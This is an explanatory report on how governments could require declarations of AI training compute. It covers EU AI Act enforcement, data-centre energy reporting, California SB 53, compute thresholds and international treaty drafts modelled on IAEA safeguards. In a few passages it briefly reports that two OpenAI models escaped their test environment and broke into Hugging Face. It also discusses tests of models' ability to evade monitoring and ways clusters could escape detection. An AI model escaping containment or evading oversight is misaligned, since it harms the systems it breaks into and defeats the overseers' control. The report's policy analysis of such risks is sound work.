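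These duties cover a model's training but not the provider's hardware. The Commission would know that the training took 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but the provider would not have to list its clusters or declare how many chips it had left for other work. The Act also applies only to models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The BIS proposal was not limited to models on the market.

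These duties on model providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its powers as demanding documents and information, evaluating models, ordering corrections and imposing fines. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than the American nuclear penalty of roughly $40,000. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act to December 2027 and August 2028, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes those delays as applying to high-risk AI systems, and enforcement against model providers went ahead.

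The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. He had found the office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria.

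The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for finding a model that nobody has notified. Outsiders cannot see a training run, and it does not leave physical traces as a uranium experiment does, but dozens of employees may know roughly how many chips it used.

Notifying the Commission that a model exists gives it little warning of what the model will do. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". To learn of such events sooner, the Commission depends on the separate duty to report serious incidents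 and on asking questions itself.

### What data centres report about energy

The EU collects information about computing hardware for a different purpose, energy efficiency. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Owners and operators report data such as floor area, electricity and water use, renewable energy and reused waste heat. The first reports were due in September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May each year. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

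The 500-kilowatt threshold is very low for AI training. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, so fewer than 400 chips would reach it. The 10,000 chips in the example would need about 13 megawatts, or 26 times the threshold. Any single European data centre where a model could be trained with 10²⁵ operations in an ordinary time would therefore be large enough to have to report.

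But the energy figures do not show what the computers are used for. A data centre that trains AI models can use as much electricity as one that stores photographs or processes bank payments. Many operators also rent out space to customers who bring their own servers. These operators can read the electricity meter but may not know which chips their customers have installed, so they could file a complete and accurate report without knowing that one of those customers is an AI developer.

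The EU publishes the results only as national and EU-wide totals. The directive expects operators to publish information about their own data centres, but lets them withhold business secrets. As with the American nuclear reports, these limits make it harder to spot operators that have not reported, although a large new data centre is easy to see.

Governments had until October 2025 to write the directive into national law, more than a year after the first reporting deadline in September 2024. An operator that sent nothing by that first deadline may therefore have faced no national penalty. The AI Act avoids this problem for models because it binds companies directly, as Euratom's regulations do, and the Commission itself enforces the rules on models.

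A government that wanted to use these reports to find large AI clusters would need to add only a few questions, such as how many AI chips a data centre has, what type they are, and who its largest tenants are. It already has the addresses, which nuclear regulators often lack. But the new questions would touch on commercial secrets far more than questions about water use do, so operators would probably resist them.

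### American state laws

After the federal proposal lapsed, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the BIS draft. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

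SB 53 uses computing power only to decide which models it covers and does not require anyone to declare clusters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) summarises their main subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

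California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Enforcing a newer California bill would require much more information about computing. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The laboratories would submit monthly safety reports, which an independent party would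 have to verify, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter.

To limit the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to certain projects, officials would need to know the laboratory's total computing power and how much each project uses. The BIS proposal did not include either among its compulsory questions. Researchers would also have to decide which projects count. A team that uses a model to fix errors in its training software is in some sense using AI to improve AI. Deciding whether to report that work would be at least as hard as deciding when basic chemistry becomes work on reprocessing.

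### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, cited on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

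Even if the BIS rule had been in force, Anthropic would not have had to notify BIS of those training runs. The models are also not "frontier models" as SB 53 defines them, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model does not apply. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ is more likely to cover them, but Anthropic said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and some may be close to the EU threshold.

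In 2024 BIS wrote that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", because it meant to cover the next generation of models. The Commerce Department was supposed to update the threshold over time, and BIS thought this might limit the number of additional companies that had to report. It therefore expected to raise the threshold as computing became cheaper. Better training methods have since become a reason to lower it.

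If new methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the second, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the third and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the fourth. A developer building it in the fourth year would owe no notice even in the EU. The most capable models may still exceed 10²⁶, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably do. If so, a 10²⁶ threshold would still cover the few strongest models but miss many that are only slightly less capable.

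Outsiders cannot easily check such figures. Nesov had earlier guessed that the first training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the estimate after Kaplan's statement. A regulator that relied on such guesses to find missing reports would have contacted a company that did not have to file one. It would instead need records of chips and running time from the developer or the cluster's owner.

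Some oppose the obvious remedy of lowering the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November 2026 that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's statement undermines that comparison, since most of the 2026 Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold.

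Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ would include smaller companies. Renting 10,000 chips for 29 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But at $200 an hour, the 333 hours of reporting that BIS's forecast implies for each company would add only about $67,000, or half a percent of the rental cost. His objection is stronger against a law that also requires expensive safety tests. A legislature could set a low threshold for reports and a higher one, or a revenue test like California's, for everything else.

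Another option is to measure what a model can do instead of computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage when models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

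Such tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but a company can run them only once it has a model to test. It can estimate the number of computing operations before training begins, from the number of chips and days it has booked, so a threshold in operations is still useful for advance notice, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

Clusters may be a steadier way to find the companies than training runs, because better training methods do not take a cluster below 10²⁰ operations a second, and faster chips bring more clusters above it. With chips five times as fast as those in the example, 20,000 would be enough to reach the threshold. The BIS draft would have let officials question a company once it met either threshold, so a developer with a large cluster of its own could have had to answer questions about its models even if every training run stayed below 10²⁶. The draft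 would have been weaker for developers that rent computing power by the month, because they could have argued that they never came into possession of a cluster. BIS would then have had to learn about them from the cluster's owner, who did not have to name its customers unless BIS asked.

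## International proposals for declaring AI computing power

Governments do not yet have a treaty on AI computing power, but researchers have drafted several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of these drafts. Seven include a register of where AI chips are, and five require information on how people use them. Only four set limits on training. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷.

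### A draft treaty with a chip register

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the lowest limit of the proposals and is a full treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than people until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would do roughly the IAEA's job.

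Under the proposed treaty, anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would report them to a domestic authority. The threshold BIS proposed for clusters is about 6,000 times higher. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would send the technical body a register of the reported clusters, with the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

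States would also declare every training run above 10²² operations before it started, and give the technical body access to all of its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve each run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, with a few exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

A university laboratory with three servers of eight H100s each would have to report, but one with two would not, because the rule covers only clusters of more than 16 chips. If another department kept two more servers in the same building as those two, though, all 32 chips would probably count as one cluster, because the definition covers chips that are physically together. As with research on reprocessing, someone in the central administration would have to find out what each group had. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 24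 chips reach 10²² operations in about five days, so even a week-long experiment would need the inspectors' approval. Under the draft, most clusters this small would also have to move to larger monitored data centres, where the group could use its chips remotely.

Domestic authorities would look for unreported clusters by comparing the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. They could also interview technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. Other states would contribute satellite images and intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

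The timetable for this search extends past the treaty's own deadline. Scher and colleagues expect officials to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and they allow two years to find the rest. A state could therefore submit its register in good faith on day 120 with many small clusters missing.

### Checking what the chips have done

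A register of chips does not show what they are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, deals mainly with that problem. Its methods are limited to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it does not draft a treaty or set a legal threshold. The developer would declare which models, data and code it had used. Other states would check that the declaration was true, that the known data centres had done no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden data centres. In the IAEA's terms, the first check is for correctness and the other two are for completeness.

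Suppose the company in the previous section declares a single training run on its 10,000 chips. Verifiers could rerun parts of it on a separate, secured cluster and compare the results. They could also use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computing. If the declared run accounted for only two-thirds of that total, they would ask about the rest. The IAEA makes a similar comparison when it balances a state's uranium accounts.

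Computing is harder to measure than uranium, however. If verifiers knew only that the chips' utilisation had been between 30 and 50 percent, that uncertainty could hide a run sixteen times the limit in the MIRI draft. Good meters should narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues list modelling utilisation and power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Their approach has an advantage for companies, because devices that both sides had vetted could do much of the checking without revealing the model or the data. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify a declaration, each largely independent of the others:

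- security features in the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could use the last three with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for their loyalty. Without much more research, developers could probably get around the first three.

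*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more modest plan. Participating countries would give every state-of-the-art AI chip an identity number and track its ownership from manufacture to destruction. They could also share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs. National totals would reveal few company secrets. But they wouldn't identify sites for inspectors to visit, so other states would have to take the figures largely on trust until the agreement reached its later stages, which include security features in the chips.

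### How the proposals compare with nuclear practice

Like the Additional Protocol, the MIRI draft makes the state responsible for what its companies report, but it requires reports that are more frequent and much more detailed.

| | Additional Protocol | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Within 180 days | Within 120 days |
| Updates | Yearly; quarterly for exports | At least every 90 days |
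| Minimum size | None for research | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Detail about a project | Brief description | All training code and data |
| Private research | "Every reasonable effort", in three fields | Controlled or banned if it advances AI towards superintelligence |
| Military activities | The United States may leave them out | On the register, with less intrusive checks |
| Collector | National authority or Euratom | National authority |
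| Records for checking | Good for mines, poor for factories | Sales records of chips and servers |
| Inspection | Selective visits | Continuous monitoring, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |

The number of respondents depends almost entirely on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, so an agency that monitored only the largest data centres would have roughly as many sites to cover. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many of them have no AI chips, but officials would have to find out which ones do. The United States, by contrast, received nuclear reports from fewer than 100 locations and sites for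 2010.

#### Records of who bought the chips

Chip sales records are the best reason to think compute declarations could be more complete than nuclear ones. No equivalent records exist for makers of reactor parts. AI chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with these companies' records could write to every large buyer.

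Without such powers, the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with only 15 percent of the chips, though it was not an attempt to find them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for most of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million. One percent of those, or 10,000 chips, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 1.2 days if they were as fast as H100s and in one place, at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

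Under the draft, only domestic authorities would see the full sales records, while international inspectors would check samples. The national collector could then protect customers' names, much as BIS stands between an American company and the IAEA. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster would control the best evidence of it.

#### Rented chips

A machine shop that makes control rods normally owns its machines, but an AI developer may rent all its chips. If the company in the earlier example rented all 10,000, a register of owners would list the cloud provider and not the developer. The MIRI draft addresses this by monitoring chips regardless of who uses them. A register that records only ownership would need a second report, either from the developer or from the provider about its customers.

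Collecting declarations from both providers and developers would be better, because officials could compare a provider's record that a developer used 10,000 chips for 90 days with the developer's account of its training run, as the IAEA can compare one state's exports with another's imports. A developer that split its work among providers in three countries would be harder to follow, because each provider would see only part of the work. Training a model across distant data centres is difficult, but methods that need less bandwidth are among the trends that Koopmanschap and Barten say could make thresholds harder to maintain.

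#### Software that lowers the threshold

The protocol's list of nuclear manufacturing activities stays useful for a long time because equipment such as centrifuge rotors keeps the same function. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. To keep the same control, governments would have to lower the threshold for clusters at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

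The draft lets the head of the technical body change thresholds at once for 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. An amendment to the protocol's annexes takes four months to apply. But changing thresholds quickly is of little use if officials can't find the smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and, by Scher and colleagues' figures, could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in 117 days.

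Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is only one test with public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but facilities are harder to find when someone is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Lower thresholds cannot work indefinitely, so the draft also restricts research. The protocol requires states to declare little about private research, whereas the draft covers any work that would greatly reduce the computing needed for advanced AI, whoever pays for it. Each government would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers. This may be feasible for the best-known people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A student who stumbles on a more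 efficient training method is a harder case, like the chemist whose basic research turns into process development. The draft includes a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries, but students could use it only if they recognised that they had made one.

#### Secrets and military data centres

Training code and data are much of what an AI company has to sell, so they are worth far more to a competitor than the brief descriptions on the nuclear forms. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's staff could see the code and data only under supervision, a log would record who looked at what, and inspectors could not take storage devices away.

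These precautions protect a company from a careless inspector but not from the United States and China. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered. A French or Japanese developer would be sharing information with the home governments of its strongest competitors. IAEA staff, by contrast, have a duty to keep industrial secrets. The draft requires the sharing because neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on an international body's word alone, but it would make companies in other countries reluctant to report fully. If the methods of Baker and colleagues worked, they would suit those companies better.

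Military and intelligence data centres would be registered, but inspectors there would rely more on instruments and less on physical access. This looks stricter than the national security exclusion in the American nuclear rules, although either of the Executive Council's two initial members could block a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected undeclared site, on its own territory. Such inspections would need the consent of every council member.

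The nuclear exclusion does limited damage because the IAEA is not looking for a secret programme in the United States. A compute treaty, however, would exist largely to let the United States and China check on each other, so giving each a veto would leave a much larger gap, though both could still use satellites and spies.

### The case for an IAEA for AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls the IAEA a "vital role model". It argues that the agency's mix of methods makes cheating detectable in practice, citing the agency's work on undeclared nuclear activities in Iran and on discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. It proposes combining customer checks by cloud companies, tracking of components, tamper-resistant monitoring of chips and audits of data centres.

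The two examples support inspection in general more strongly than they support collecting reports from companies. The North Korean discrepancies emerged before the Additional Protocol existed, and Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA had intelligence from member states in the Iranian case. The examples still show that an agency with several sources can catch a false declaration.

Another argument is that nuclear verification was also hard. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, summarises a 2023 study in which Baker concluded that AI verification might prove no harder than what arms inspectors have already done. This would require governments to focus on things they can check, such as chips, and to develop the methods in advance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that governments can limit AI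 development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections of data centres as usable today, although they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that within two years states could set up joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The fences and cameras that most large data centres already have would probably be enough for this.

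The nuclear bargain may also work for AI chips. Under the NPT, states that accept safeguards get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Both the MIRI draft and the chip registry plan would make it hard for countries outside the agreement to buy the best chips. A government without its own chip factories would then have a strong reason to collect honest reports, as long as the few supplier countries stay in the agreement.

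### The case against

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the most direct objection, that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA could not hold states to account without physical evidence as good as the IAEA's. The IAEA can do so because its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material.

This objection applies much more to training runs than to chips. Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers about as easily as they can for centrifuges. But chips look the same after an illegal training run as after a legal one, and swabbing the walls will not reveal what they computed. Inspectors could therefore check a register of large clusters with present methods, but checking a declaration of everything the clusters computed would depend on technology that Baker and colleagues still consider unfinished.

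The same work notes that the IAEA often identifies violations it cannot end, and cites more than two decades of dispute over Iran. North Korea is better evidence for this point than for Al Ramiah and colleagues' argument. The agency caught the country's false declaration, but North Korea left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Delay could do even more harm with AI, because a large cluster can complete a dangerous training run in weeks.

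Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips but see two limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, which is impossible with uranium. The MIRI draft limits only further training of models that are already public, since governments cannot recall them. Even a perfect register of chips would not show who has a copy of a stolen model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

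*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not run export controls. States run them, both individually and through groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agency would likewise depend on the governments of chip-exporting countries for its most valuable records, and a trade dispute between those governments could cut off its access.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

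No international agreement or plan that governments had announced by early December 2026 appears to require compute declarations. Talks between the United States and China matter most, because the two countries lead in AI and most proposals would need both to take part. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

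Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A list of chips would not help much to verify the agreement, which concerns who makes decisions rather than how much computing power an army has.

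Other governments have been more interested in testing. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States did not join them. In *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, Hallas (2026) compared the idea to a global body that Anthropic had proposed. Mandatory testing would probably lead to some duty to report, because a tester has to know that a model exists.

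Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office describes human control of AI as the compact's central principle in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks. Governments receive incident reports after something has gone wrong, whereas they could use compute declarations to learn in advance who was able to train a dangerous model. The compact also faces the same political obstacle as the more ambitious treaties. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

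Scher and colleagues describe a slower route to their treaty. The two powers would start with a joint statement and limited declarations about AI hardware. Later they would open a secure line between senior officials and confidentially brief each other once a year on their most important AI systems. These briefings would cover the hardware each system ran on and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not weights or algorithms. The two powers would also give each other notice of major training runs. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles the secure line, but neither government has announced any declarations to go with it.
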